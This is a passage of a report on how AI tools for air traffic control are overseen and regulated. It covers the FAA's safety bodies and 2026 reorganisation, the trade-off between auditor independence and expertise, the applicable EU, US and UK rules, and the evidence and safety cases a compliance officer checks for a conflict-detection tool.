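The closest is the ATO's own safety office, Safety and Technical Training (AJI). The FAA's organisation chart for April 2026 places it under the ATO's chief operating officer, alongside the unit that runs air traffic services. The FAA's *Air Traffic Safety Oversight* (2024), an order signed by the agency's Administrator, requires the ATO's safety service to be organisationally independent of the part that delivers services, and requires spot inspections by people independent of the unit they inspect. AJI is therefore a second-line body, separate from the controllers but under the same chief operating officer.

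The next is the Air Traffic Safety Oversight Service (AOV), which acts as the authority. The order places it in the FAA's aviation safety organisation, outside the ATO, to avoid "perceived, potential, or actual conflicts of interest". Since 2024 its director has reported to the head of that organisation and directly to the Administrator. AOV decides which ATO records it needs, and the ATO must give it access. It can demand a corrective action plan and order the ATO to stop a procedure if a significant unsafe condition warrants it. It had these powers when an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025.

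The ATO's own risk rating largely determines whether AOV must approve the safeguards around a new AI tool. Before it introduces a system, the ATO identifies the hazards and rates each risk as high, medium or low. AOV must approve the controls on a high-risk hazard before the ATO can go ahead, but the ATO may accept medium and low risks itself. If an ATO panel rates the risk that controllers will over-rely on a tool as medium, the tool can enter service without AOV approving the safeguards against over-reliance.

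AOV has ways to catch a rating that is too low. The ATO must tell it about every planned risk panel, to which it may send an observer, and must give it continuous access to the hazard tracking system. AOV also has to approve any change to separation standards, so a tool that altered the minimum distance between aircraft would need its approval whatever the risk rating. To use these powers well, AOV needs staff who can recognise an underrated AI hazard. The order requires it to have enough qualified technical staff but does not mention machine learning skills.

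AOV and the ATO both answer to the FAA Administrator, who is responsible for delivering new technology as well as for overseeing its safety. *FAA Seeks Ownership Stake in Air Traffic AI Contractor* (Ryan, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the FAA was negotiating a possible equity stake in Air Space Intelligence, its air traffic AI contractor. As a part-owner, the FAA might get fuller access to the company's records than it would as a customer. But this would create a second conflict of interest, because AOV would be judging the use of a product from which its own agency stood to profit.

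The third body, the Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General (DOT OIG), is outside the FAA. Congress established such offices in 1978 to review federal programmes independently. In the 2025 fiscal year, the DOT OIG issued 49 audit reports with 233 recommendations across the whole department. It can publish findings that the FAA would prefer not to make public, but it cannot order the FAA to switch off a tool. The president can also remove an inspector general.

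One of its audits shows a benefit and a drawback of that distance. From October 2024 to January 2026, the office examined 45 of the FAA's high-impact computer systems, and FedScoop reported that the agency was failing to apply baseline security controls to them. The auditors relied on documents and interviews, and a supplier could update an AI model several times in the roughly 15 months the work took.

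The inspector general also runs a hotline, which lets staff report concerns without going through their managers. The DOT OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) counts 1,335 hotline contacts across all forms of transport in the six months to March 2026. The office opened 82 investigations and preliminary reviews in the same period, so most contacts probably led to neither. Controllers can also report through the ATO's voluntary safety reporting programme. The committee that reviews their reports must include the ATO, AOV and the controllers' union, so management does not review them alone.

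### What the FAA's 2026 reorganisation changes

In January 2026 the FAA (2026) announced the largest reorganisation in its history. A new office will run a single safety management system for the whole agency and take over safety management work from five other parts of the FAA. Another organisation will continue the oversight and certification work of the former aviation safety organisation. According to AIN's *FAA Reorg Creates SMS, AAM Units, Streamlines Activities* (2026), that organisation will be under the deputy administrator, which would make AOV's direct line to the Administrator more important.

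It is unclear where AOV will end up. The planned structure in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Oversight Certification Organization (AVS) Realignment (PASS)* (2026), a set of August briefing slides, includes offices for aerospace medicine, flight standards and aircraft certification but omits AOV. The omission does not prove that AOV will move, because the FAA prepared the slides for PASS, a union of aviation safety specialists, and PASS's *Proposed FAA Realignment* says the briefing concentrated on the areas where the union's members work.

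If AOV stays in the oversight organisation, the separation in the 2024 order can continue. If it moves to the new safety management office, its staff may have to judge a system that their colleagues run. The FAA would also have to rewrite the order, because it delegates oversight of the ATO through the head of aviation safety.

Under the FAA's *Mission Readiness Services (AJV) Reorganization* (2026), the ATO unit formerly called Safety becomes Operational Systems Intelligence and gains the regional quality control groups, which carry out external checks on facilities. Those groups used to be in the same service unit as the staff who write air traffic procedures. The move makes it easier for them to say that a procedure is at fault, though they remain inside the ATO.

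The FAA (2026) also says in briefing slides that the ATO will pass some functions to the new safety management office, and that the Security and Intelligence Organization will take over investigative work from the Office of Audit and Evaluation, which handles whistleblower complaints about aviation safety. In April the Office of Audit and Evaluation had no director, and AOV and the ATO's safety office had acting heads. An acting head may be as capable as a permanent one but is usually easier to replace, which is a weakness in a job that involves giving superiors bad news.

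According to PASS, the FAA expected to make the changes in October 2026 and intended to leave pay, work locations and job assignments alone. It described the changes as a realignment of management reporting lines. Such a realignment can matter more than a change in job description for staff who check other staff's work.

### Why distance can cost understanding

Moving safety specialists out of the ATO would free them from the ATO's chief operating officer, but it would also take them further from the people who know how the tools behave. AI makes this old problem of auditing worse. The argument has four steps:

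1. A check adds most to the provider's own word when the checker did not build, buy or run the tool and does not answer to anyone who did.
2. To check a learned model properly, the checker must understand how the developer chose the data, trained the model and tested it, and where it is likely to fail.
3. The people who understand this best work for developers and suppliers, because they learned it by building such models.
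4. The most independent checkers therefore tend to understand the tool least, and the people who understand it best are the least independent.

The first step is sound, although independence comes in degrees. An engineer who left the supplier five years ago is a better choice than one who left last month.

Only some checks require expertise in machine learning. An auditor can find without it that a controller's training has lapsed, that the supplier updated the model without telling the provider, or that someone relaxed the pass mark after seeing the test results. The auditor can also learn a good deal by running the tool on traffic whose outcome is already known and counting the errors. The auditor does need that expertise to judge whether the traffic was varied enough, or to work out why the tool failed.

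The third step combines knowledge of how learned models fail in general with knowledge of the particular tool, such as which airports the training data left out or which early versions performed badly. A provider can hire people with the general knowledge from universities, research institutes and other providers, but they lack knowledge of the particular tool. The supplier has to disclose that information, and if it refuses, the provider cannot make up for the gap by hiring.

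The conclusion is therefore too strong as a general rule. A provider can have both independence and understanding if it pays for specialists and the supplier opens its records. If either condition fails, the provider has to trade one for the other. Staffing is a common weak point. The audit of the FAA's work at United found a third of the posts vacant, and Behm (2026), the department's deputy inspector general, told a House committee that the FAA could improve safety by strengthening inspector staffing.

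Too much distance between auditors and developers can also do harm. In IIA-Australia's *Connecting the dots* (2026), leaders in the profession warn that overemphasizing independence has led some audit functions to isolate themselves. An auditor who avoids the developers for fear of being influenced will miss much of what they know. It is safer to let developers explain and demonstrate the tool while someone else chooses the tests and signs the conclusion.

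### Ways to get both

Outside assessors can be both independent and skilled, provided the supplier does not choose them. Democrats on the House transportation committee want the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to review how the FAA assessed the risks of SMART, its AI tool for planning traffic. The FAA would not pay the reviewers or control their careers. Johnsson (2026), in *Democratic lawmakers take aim at FAA’s new AI-driven air traffic tool*, reported the request in October. A month later, House Democrats were asking the FAA for details of SMART's safety testing, staff training and oversight, according to Ryan (2026), in *Lawmakers Question FAA’s Nationwide AI Rollout*. A review that begins once a tool is in use can lead to corrections but cannot inform the decision to introduce it.

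A private assessor can start earlier but has a commercial interest in being hired again. The audit committee could appoint the assessor and agree the fee before anyone sees a result. It could also require the assessor to send the full report to the committee and management at the same time, so that nobody can soften it before the committee reads it.

Rotation addresses a different risk, that an auditor who works with the same developers for years begins to share their assumptions. It helps only if the provider has competent auditors to rotate, and replacing them all at once would lose what they had learned. With two auditors on four-year terms that start two years apart, the provider always has one person with at least two years' experience of the tool and gets a newcomer every second year.

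Audit rights in the supplier's contract address the disclosure problem most directly. EASA's guidance gives compliance staff access to contractors where necessary, but a supplier that never agreed to that access may refuse or delay. AOV could face the same obstacle, because an internal FAA order binds the ATO, not its software suppliers. The contract should cover a description of the training data, the results of both failed and successful tests, notice of every update, and the right to question the engineers. A provider has to negotiate these terms before it buys, because it loses bargaining power once controllers depend on the tool.

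Suppliers can fairly object that training methods can be trade secrets and that a provider may also buy from their competitors. Auditors could read the sensitive material at the supplier's premises under a confidentiality agreement and publish only their conclusions. This would protect the secrets, but others would have to trust conclusions they cannot check. Formal rights are also useful only if someone uses them, as the inspectors at United showed. Under the UK CAA's *AMC1 ORO.GEN.200(a)(6) Management system*, which applies to airlines, operators should monitor outsourced work for compliance with the contract. If an air traffic provider did the same for an AI supplier, a vague contract would leave its auditors with little to check.

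Pooled specialists would suit small providers best. Ten providers that could each pay for a fifth of a post could together employ two full-time experts, and no single provider could threaten their jobs by cutting its share. The experts would also see the same product at several sites, so they could tell a local fault from a general one. But a blind spot in a team of two would affect all ten providers. EUROCONTROL has the expertise to host the pool, but it also builds tools such as the approach spacing aid, so someone from outside would need to judge those. The specialists would also have to refuse design work, because a provider short of expertise will want their advice before it buys a tool, and whoever gives that advice should not audit the result.

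## Which rules an AI air traffic tool is checked against

Auditors need a list of requirements to check an AI air traffic tool against. A compliance officer has to compile it from aviation law, equipment rules, AI law and industry standards, and note whether each requirement is binding, recommended or still a draft. A provider that overlooks a binding rule may put a tool into service unlawfully, and one that treats a draft as law may spend months on requirements that later change.

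The officer starts by describing the tool, because most of the rules depend on what it is for and who runs it. For example, a service provider might buy a conflict-detection tool for its high-altitude sectors. A learned model predicts where each aircraft will be over the next 15 minutes and highlights pairs that may come too close, and the controller decides what to do about them. In EASA's classification, this is a Level 1A tool.

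The research partnership SESAR numbers its levels differently from EASA. *Innovative approaches to approval and certification* (Contissa, Galli and colleagues, 2024) matches EASA's Level 1A to SESAR's Level 0, and EASA's Level 2B to SESAR's Level 3. If a supplier describes a product as "Level 3", the officer needs to know which scale the supplier is using. At SESAR's Level 3, controllers can still assign tasks to the automation or keep them, while at EASA's Level 3 the tool may run with little or no human involvement.

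### The European safety assessment

The main binding rules in the European Union are in the European Commission's Regulation 2017/373. It covers any change to a provider's functional system, which consists of its procedures, people and equipment. A new conflict-detection tool changes all three, so the regulation applies to it even though the text never mentions machine-learning models.

The provider must first notify its authority of every planned change, including those it thinks have no effect on safety. The notice gives the planned date of entry into service, describes the change and its impact, and names whoever is in charge of the safety argument. The provider must also supply further information if the authority requests it, and inform other service providers that the change affects. Slides from a CANSO-EUROCONTROL (2019) workshop (CANSO is the trade association of air traffic service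 providers) reproduce the rule, ATM/ANS.OR.A.045. A supplier's retrained model should count as a change, since it can behave differently from the model the provider assessed.

The authority then decides whether to review the provider's argument. It must review the argument if the likelihood that it is complex or unfamiliar to the provider, combined with the severity of the change's possible consequences, is significant. A provider's first learned conflict detector would probably qualify on both counts, but a fifth update to the same tool might not, even if it greatly changed the model.

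Whether or not the authority reviews the argument, the provider must carry out a safety assessment under ATS.OR.205. The assessment has six parts, and EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance (AMC) and Guidance Material (GM) to Part-ATS* (2017) offers at least one way of complying with each. For the conflict-detection tool, the provider would:

1. Identify the hazards, such as a missed conflict, a late warning or a run of false alarms.
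2. Set safety criteria for the change and justify them.
3. Analyse the risks that the change creates.
4. Compare those risks with the criteria and reduce them where necessary.
5. Verify that the assessment covers the whole change and that the change meets the criteria.
6. Specify what to monitor in service to show that the criteria are still met.

The assessment must also cover the tool's move into service and any planned way of working when it is partly or wholly unavailable. The provider must use a complete, documented and valid argument to show "with sufficient confidence" that the criteria are right and will stay satisfied.

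Under ATS.OR.210, the criteria must be specific and verifiable, and meeting them must normally predict that the service will be at least as safe after the change as before. This test applies to the service, so a better tool can still fail it. Suppose an existing tool misses one conflict in 500 and controllers notice 95 per cent of those, so that both miss one conflict in 10,000. A new tool misses only one in 1,000, but controllers come to rely on it and notice only 80 per cent of its misses, so that both now miss one conflict in 5,000. By this measure the service has become half as safe, although an assessment of the software alone would show an improvement.

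The regulation has exceptions that let a provider accept a temporary loss of safety if later improvement will offset it, or a permanent loss if the change has other benefits, provided the provider justifies the loss and the overall risk stays acceptable. An auditor should closely examine any AI project that relies on the second exception, since the other benefit will often be more traffic or fewer staff.

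Organisations that support air traffic control without providing it, such as suppliers of surveillance data, weather information or flow management, follow a different rule, ATM/ANS.OR.C.005. Such an organisation cannot easily calculate collision risk because it does not control how others use its service, so it carries out a safety support assessment, which has to show that the service will behave only as specified in a specified context. This is hard to show for a learned model, because its designers cannot list everything it will do. The organisation can make this workable by specifying limits on the size and frequency of errors and the conditions in which those limits hold. If the conflict-detection tool takes its positions from a surveillance company that has started using machine learning, the officer needs both assessments and has to check that the conditions in one match the assumptions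 in the other.

EASA lets small, simple providers manage everyday safety risk with hazard checklists. They must still assess changes under ATS.OR.205, so a small airport cannot approve an AI tool by filling in a standard checklist.

EASA's *AMC and GM to Part-ATS* (2019) added a means of compliance for software, based on an EU regulation that 2017/373 had repealed. This method relies heavily on tracing requirements through to the finished program, so it suits the tool's display and alarm logic better than its learned model. A provider may use another method, and will probably need one for the learned model.

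### European rules for the equipment

Until 2023, EU law left most checking of air traffic equipment to providers and national authorities. Two regulations adopted that year gave EASA a direct role. According to EASA's *NPA 2025-06* (2025), Regulation 2023/1768 covers the certification and declaration of equipment, and Regulation 2023/1769 covers the approval of the organisations that design or produce it.

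Regulation 2023/1768 sorts equipment by function:

- Equipment that supports controllers in separating aircraft or preventing collisions, or that carries their communications with pilots, needs a certificate from EASA.
- Equipment that sends or receives signals for navigation, surveillance or other communications needs a declaration from an approved design organisation that the design complies.
- Most other equipment, including flow management systems, needs a statement of compliance, which the provider itself may issue.

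On a plain reading, the conflict-detection tool falls in the first group because controllers use it to keep aircraft apart. The supplier would need approval as a design organisation, and the provider would have to confirm that the equipment has its certificate before connecting it. For a learned model that forecasts demand for the network, a statement of compliance could be enough. Transitional arrangements apply to older equipment, so if the supplier adds the model to an existing system, the officer should find out which arrangement covered that system and whether it still applies after the addition.

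EASA certifies a tool's design against technical specifications, usually for sale to many providers. The safety assessment under ATS.OR.205 is meant to establish whether one provider's controllers can use the tool safely in their own airspace. The provider can use the certificate as evidence in that assessment, but not as a replacement for it.

EASA is also revising the specifications used for certificates, declarations and statements of compliance. *NPA 2025-10* (2025) proposed changes, and EASA took comments from 12 December 2025 to 11 March 2026. An officer should record which edition EASA applied to the tool, because an auditor who uses a later edition may fault the tool for not meeting requirements that did not apply at the time.

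### EASA's proposals for AI

EASA has two sets of AI documents in progress, and neither is binding. The more advanced is NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment, which EASA published as a draft for comment on 10 November 2025. It contains what EASA calls detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness. According to AINonline's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025), these cover AI assurance, human factors and ethics, and allow for controlled experiments in lower-risk areas.

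The proposal covers AI that assists people (EASA's Level 1) or works with them (Level 2). Comments closed in March 2026. In September, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that EASA had not yet responded to them. A second proposal, which EASA had planned for 2026, will adapt the general specifications to each part of aviation.

That second proposal matters more to air traffic providers. EASA's *Terms of Reference for rulemaking task RMT.0742* lists the regulations the agency intends to amend, including 2017/373, both equipment regulations and the rules on controllers' licences. EASA can issue specifications and guidance on its own authority, but only the Commission can amend the regulations, and EASA must first send it an opinion. A binding AI requirement for air traffic providers is therefore still several steps away.

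The other document is the proposed third issue of EASA's Concept Paper, published in June 2026. It extends the guidance to Level 3 and to more techniques, including reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules. EASA took comments until 12 August and described the third issue as the last concept paper planned under its current roadmap. The second issue, published in 2024, is final but is still guidance, and the rulemaking task is based on it. For a Level 1A tool that learns from recorded traffic, the second issue covers most of what the officer needs.

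An auditor cannot record a finding against a draft, because a finding is a failure to meet a requirement. But a provider can make a draft a requirement by writing it into its own procedures or the supplier's contract. If the provider states in its safety case that the supplier tested the model according to the 2024 guidance, the auditor can check that claim. This is a sensible way to use the drafts if the documents name the edition, because a commitment to follow "EASA's AI guidance" would let anyone choose the most convenient version.

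### How the EU AI Act reaches air traffic control

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Many industry summaries assume that these include most AI in aviation, and two of them make claims that do not hold for the conflict-detection tool. Squire Patton Boggs' *Why are product conformity regimes relevant to high-risk AI systems* says that many aerospace systems are likely to count as high-risk because aircraft and their parts need certification. *EASA AI Trustworthiness Framework for Aviation*, by the software vendor iFactory, goes further, saying that all high-risk aviation AI will need CE marking, the manufacturer's mark of conformity with EU product law.

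An AI system can be high-risk in two ways. Article 6(1) covers a system that is a product covered by one of the laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, if the product needs a third-party conformity assessment. Article 6(2) covers a system with one of the uses listed in Annex III.

Annex I lists the EU's main civil aviation law, Regulation 2018/1139, only in part. The text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya limits the entry to the design, production and marketing of aircraft "where it concerns unmanned aircraft" and their engines, parts and remote controls. Even if that wording were read to include aircraft with pilots, it would not cover a screen in a control centre.

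Annex III lists safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic management, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but not in air traffic management. The tool is therefore not currently high-risk by either route. The Commission can add uses to the annex, so an officer should check it again from time to time.

Annex I does cover some aviation products, but it lists them in Section B, and Article 2(2) exempts high-risk systems related to Section B products from most of the Act. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted in July 2026, rewrote that article but kept the exemption. The provisions that still apply are the classification rule, a new provision for real-world testing, and a group of mostly technical articles that amend other laws or deal with transition. Rules on regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised test environments, apply only where aviation law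 has incorporated the Act's high-risk requirements. The duties to obtain CE marking and to register the system do not apply, so iFactory's claim is wrong even for a high-risk drone.

The Act instead affects air traffic control through Article 108, which amends Regulation 2018/1139. SpringLex's *Article 108 Amendments to Regulation (EU) 2018/1139* shows that one amendment is to Article 43 of that regulation, which lets the Commission make detailed rules for air traffic providers. When these rules cover AI systems that are safety components, the Commission must take into account the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the AI Act. *Development of a Holistic Assessment Framework for the Design of AI-Based Automation* (Stroeve, Kirwan and Everdij, 2026) summarises these requirements as risk management, data governance, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy,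 robustness and cybersecurity.

Article 108 binds the Commission but not providers or their suppliers. "Taken into account" is weaker than "applied", because the Commission can adapt a requirement to aviation or conclude that existing rules already meet it. Article 108 also leaves out Section 3 of the same chapter, which sets duties for the companies that supply and use high-risk systems. EASA's November 2025 proposal is the first large step towards rules that implement Article 108.

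The July 2026 amendments changed several things that an officer might have noted from older summaries:

- Articles 102 to 110 of the Act, including Article 108, have applied since 27 July 2026.
- The high-risk requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to products covered by Annex I. The original general date was 2 August 2026.
- The instruction to take the AI requirements into account now appears in seven more articles of the aviation law, including those on controllers and their training organisations. The European Union describes this as a technical correction that works "without interfering with existing governance, conformity assessment and enforcement mechanisms".
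- The definition of a safety component is narrower. A component qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Software used solely for convenience or efficiency does not qualify unless its failure would be dangerous.

The new definition affects which air traffic tools future rules will cover. The conflict-detection tool qualifies because of its purpose. EUROCONTROL's approach spacing tool is partly meant to land more aircraft per hour, but it would probably qualify because too short a gap could put an aircraft in another's wake. A demand forecast is harder to classify. It is meant to improve efficiency, and a bad forecast usually causes delay, but a provider would have to consider whether it could also overload a sector enough to endanger aircraft.

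The same amendments set the Commission a deadline for machinery, where new safety requirements for AI must apply by 2 August 2028, but set none for aviation. For now, no binding EU rule specifies how representative an air traffic provider's training data must be. A provider still needs evidence about its data, because without it the provider could hardly show "with sufficient confidence" that a learned conflict detector is safe. But the provider and its authority must decide for themselves how much evidence is enough, and two authorities may reach different answers.

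Some of the AI Act does apply directly. The exemption in Article 2(2) covers only high-risk systems related to Section B products, so a tool that is not high-risk remains subject to the Act's general provisions. One of these is Article 4, on AI literacy, which means how well staff understand the AI they work with. Since July, organisations that supply AI ("providers") or use it ("deployers") must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but they need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. An air traffic service provider is normally a deployer. Aviation rules on controller training are much stricter, and an air traffic service provider that meets them for the tool will probably satisfy Article 4 for its controllers. It should check that its engineers, supervisors and compliance staff have also had training.

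Software that is never used on live traffic may still face the Act's strictest requirements. Annex III lists AI that evaluates learning outcomes in vocational training and AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance. A system that uses speech recognition and eye-tracking to grade trainee controllers could therefore count as high-risk from December 2027, even if the same provider's conflict-detection tool does not. A provider would have a good case for exemption if its system only replayed an exercise for an instructor to discuss.

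### United States

The American list comes mainly from the FAA's internal orders and manuals and from a White House instruction to federal agencies. These bind government officials, but they apply to a supplier only if the FAA writes them into the supplier's contract.

Before the FAA's Air Traffic Organization (ATO) changes the airspace system, it must carry out safety risk management under its safety management system manual. Staff describe the system, identify hazards, analyse the risk of each, assess whether that risk is acceptable, and treat it if it is not. A panel usually does this work and records it in a safety risk management document. The document lists the safety requirements, names the managers who accept the risk, and includes a plan for monitoring the hazards after the change.

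The steps resemble those in ATS.OR.205, but the two systems measure risk differently. The ATO places each hazard on a fixed matrix of severity and likelihood. European law no longer prescribes a severity scale, so each provider devises its own and justifies its criteria for the particular change. The American method makes projects easier to compare, but it requires estimating how often a hazard will occur, which is difficult for a learned model with no history in service. AOV, which oversees the ATO from elsewhere in the FAA, must approve the controls only if the risk is rated high. In Europe, the authority decides which arguments to review.

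The In-Service Decision is part of the FAA's acquisition system, the rules under which the agency buys and fields equipment. It authorises the agency to put a new system into operation, normally after testing and a trial at a first site. Reviewers use a checklist that covers much more than safety, including whether staff have been trained, whether technicians can maintain the system, whether it is secure, and who will fix the problems that testing revealed. A tool that passes the safety assessment could still be judged not ready if half the controllers have never used it.

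The officer needs to check whether the decision applies before looking for the signature. A new system bought through a major acquisition programme would normally need a signed decision. The FAA might use different procedures for a software service or an AI feature added by an update to an existing system. In that case, the file should show who chose the other route and why. Otherwise, the officer can't tell whether the missing signature reflects a legitimate alternative or a skipped step.

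The White House instruction is Memorandum M-25-21, which the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025. It requires extra precautions for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. The government presumes that this includes AI in "traffic control systems and other systems controlling physical transit", a category in the memorandum that lawmakers quoted in a letter to the transportation secretary and the head of the FAA (Office of Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, 2026).

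For high-impact AI, Section 4(b) requires an agency to:

- test the AI before deployment, in conditions that resemble its real use
- complete an impact assessment, which someone not directly involved in developing the system must review
- monitor performance and harmful effects
- train the people who use the AI
- provide for human oversight, intervention and accountability
- offer a remedy or appeal to people whom a decision harms, where appropriate
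- consult users and the public

The independent reviewer may work for the same agency as the people who want the tool. This is only modest independence by the standards of compliance oversight, since the reviewer could share a senior manager with them.

Section 4(a) gives an agency two main ways to exempt an AI system from some or all of the required practices, and both leave a written record. The agency can determine that a system in a listed category is not high-impact. Or its chief AI officer can waive a practice for one system, on the ground that following it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The FAA is part of the Department of Transportation, so the department makes these decisions. Small, time-limited pilot projects can also be exempt, but the chief AI officer must certify and track them.

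A determination could rest on the argument that controllers make every decision, so the tool's output is not a principal basis for any of them. This may be true of a tool that only duplicates an alarm controllers already have, but it would be hard to defend for the conflict-detection tool once controllers had stopped scanning for conflicts 15 minutes ahead because the tool did it for them. An auditor should therefore compare the written determination with how controllers work, and reopen the question if their habits change.

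Under the memorandum, an agency that cannot meet the minimum practices for a high-impact system is supposed to stop using it, and existing systems had to comply by April 2026. But the memorandum gives passengers, airlines and controllers no right to sue over a breach, and a later administration can replace it without Congress's approval. In their letter, the lawmakers used the memorandum as the basis for questions to the FAA about its SMART tool.

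### Britain

Because Britain kept Regulation 2017/373, a provider such as NATS must notify the UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) of the tool and carry out much the same safety assessment. EASA guidance in force at the end of 2020 also carried over, but later EU law did not. The British text of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/1139* (2018) derives from the version in force on 31 December 2020, more than three years before the AI Act, so it contains none of the instructions in Article 108 of that Act. Air traffic equipment comes under the Air Navigation Order and the CAA's own safety requirements, not the EU's 2023 equipment regulations.

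The CAA's 2024 strategy for AI builds on five principles that the British government has asked regulators to apply in their own fields: safety and robustness, transparency, fairness, accountability, and the ability to contest a decision. The principles are policy and create no new legal duty for a provider. For the conflict-detection tool, a British compliance officer would cite the binding safety assessment and use the principles to anticipate what the CAA may ask when it reviews the change. The officer can use EASA's concept papers the same way, though the CAA is free to depart from them.

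A supplier that sells the same tool in Britain and the EU should be able to use the same test results and descriptions of the training data in both. Each provider will need its own safety assessment, because the assessment depends on that provider's airspace, procedures and staff.

### The joint industry standard

None of these rules specify in detail how an engineer should develop and test a learned model, and existing software standards do not provide this detail either. Stroeve, Kirwan and Everdij describe an analysis of such standards that identified problems with tracing requirements, differences between the life cycles of learned models and conventional systems, and a lack of methods for verifying datasets.

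Two standards bodies, EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States, have been writing a joint standard, ED-324/ARP6983, to deal with this. It covers both aircraft systems and ground equipment. The work has concentrated on models trained before they enter service and then left unchanged, so it fits the conflict-detection tool but would fit poorly with a system that kept learning from live traffic.

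There is no clear public sign that an authority had accepted the standard as a means of compliance by December 2026. An officer should therefore confirm the current edition with EUROCAE or SAE, and treat a supplier's claim to be "ED-324 compliant" with caution unless the supplier names the edition or draft and says who checked compliance. The standard would become a requirement if an authority adopted it, EASA made it part of the basis for certifying the equipment, or the provider wrote it into the contract, but not through publication alone.

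### The list for one tool

For the conflict-detection tool, the officer's list would look like this in December 2026.

| Requirement | Where | Basis | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notify the authority of the change | EU, Britain | Regulation 2017/373, ATM/ANS.OR.A.045 | Binding |
| Assess the safety of the whole change and specify monitoring | EU, Britain | Regulation 2017/373, ATS.OR.205 and 210 | Binding |
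| Confirm that EASA has certified the equipment | EU | Regulation 2023/1768 | Binding, with transitional arrangements |
| Support staff's AI literacy | EU | AI Act, Article 4 | Binding |
| Show that the software behaves as intended | EU, Britain | EASA's 2019 means of compliance | Guidance; the provider may use another method |
| Meet AI-specific specifications | EU | NPA 2025-07 | Draft |
| Meet the AI Act's high-risk requirements | EU | AI Act, Article 108 | No direct duty; the Commission must consider them in new aviation rules |
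| Rate, treat and accept the risks | US | ATO safety management system manual | Binding within the FAA |
| Authorise deployment | US | In-Service Decision | Binding within the FAA where the acquisition route requires it |
| Follow the high-impact practices, or record a determination or waiver | US | M-25-21, Section 4 | Binding on the department |
| Apply the five AI principles | Britain | CAA strategy | Policy |
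| Follow a development process for learned models | All three | ED-324/ARP6983 | Voluntary unless an authority or a contract requires it |

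## What evidence shows that the AI system meets its requirements

A compliance officer needs more than a good test report to confirm that the conflict-detection tool meets its requirements. The officer needs separate records showing that the test traffic resembled the provider's own traffic, that the supplier had not trained the model on the test traffic, and that the tested version is the one controllers are using.

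### The chain of evidence

The records start with a statement of what the tool is for and end with measurements of how it performs in service. Each record depends on the earlier ones, so a weakness in an early record undermines all those after it. For example, nobody can test whether a tool works within its limits until someone has defined the limits.

| Link | What the checker asks for | What would make it insufficient |
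|---|---|---|
| Intended function | A statement of the task, the users, the decisions the tool may influence and the uses the provider rules out | It promises a benefit, such as "better awareness", that no test could contradict |
| Operational domain | Ranges for airspace, traffic, weather and data quality, and what happens outside them | The ranges are wider than the conditions in the tests |
| Hazards | A log that links each hazard to a requirement and each requirement to a test | It covers breakdowns but not wrong answers from a tool in working order |
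| Data records | Sources, cleaning steps, labelling rules and known gaps | Nobody can rebuild the data set from its sources |
| Training record | The model's design and settings, the data version and every training run | The supplier kept only the best run |
| Test results | Pass marks with the date someone set them, the test data and every failure | The test data overlap with the training data |
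| Integration tests | Results on the operational hardware, with live feeds and the real display | The developer ran them on recorded data in an office |
| Monitoring in service | Indicators, alarm limits, results and the name of whoever must act | Nobody has to do anything when an indicator passes its limit |

The conflict-detection tool's intended function might be to warn controllers in the high-altitude sectors when two aircraft are likely to lose separation in the next 15 minutes. EASA suggests that authorities also ask what a system should not be used for. For this tool, that could include approach traffic and military aircraft that fly close together on purpose.

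The operational domain is harder to write down because conditions interact. A tool may work in strong winds or with gaps in the wind data, but not with both at once. EASA's 2024 guidance therefore allows the permitted range of one parameter to depend on the value of another. It also distinguishes the domain of the whole system from that of the learned component, which can be narrower. If the provider wants to use the tool in winds of up to 150 knots but the supplier trained the model only up to 120, the checker should ask what replaces the model above 120. For example, EUROCONTROL's approach spacing tool falls back on a calculation that doesn't use machine learning.

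To identify hazards, the checker can use two steps from the seven-step method for assessing highly automated systems in *HUCAN*, by Lanzi, Spiller and colleagues. The first is to list everything that varies in an operation, including ordinary things such as sensor errors, transmission delays and differences in how fast people react. The second is to build scenarios in which these variations combine to cause harm. For example, a radar update arrives late, a pilot is slow to start a climb, and the tool assumes that the climb began at once, so its warning comes two minutes late although nothing has failed. A provider's hazard log would miss this if it covered only parts that might break.

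### How a safety case joins the evidence

The safety case has to explain why the evidence shows that a tool is safe, because sound documents do not show this by themselves. It breaks a top-level claim into progressively narrower claims until a test result or a record can settle each one. The reasoning that connects the levels is called the argument.

Project Bluebird, a partnership of NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter, built a digital twin of British high-altitude airspace to train and test AI agents that control traffic. The twin is a computer model that draws on real flight data. The project has published a worked example of an assurance case for the twin in *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, 2026). An assurance case has the same structure as a safety case but can support a claim about something other than safety.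 The top-level claim here is that the twin is accurate and faithful enough for its intended uses.

The team defines in writing each contested term in that claim, such as "sufficient accuracy" and "intended uses". The argument has four strands, covering the data, the twin's representation of the airspace, its predictions of aircraft paths, and the AI agents that rely on the twin. Each strand depends on the one before it. If the radar data are wrong, a predictor that matches them perfectly is wrong too. Within each strand, the team records its assumptions beside the evidence they affect, along with its reasons for choosing a particular measure or threshold.

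Keane and colleagues' assurance case maps the evidence that the project still has to produce, and they do not claim to have assured the twin. A provider's safety case could look just as orderly before its evidence has been produced, so a reviewer should open the documents cited in the diagram to confirm that they exist.

Suppose the safety case for the conflict-detection tool contains the claim "the tool warns of at least 999 in every 1,000 conflicts in our sectors". The evidence is the supplier's test on a year of recorded traffic from another country's control centre, and the argument is that the two airspaces are similar. A reviewer can attack this in several places:

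- The evidence may be wrong. Someone had to decide which pairs of aircraft in the recording were in conflict, and may have mislabelled some.
- The evidence may be right but not support the claim. If the other centre has few military areas, aircraft there make fewer sudden detours.
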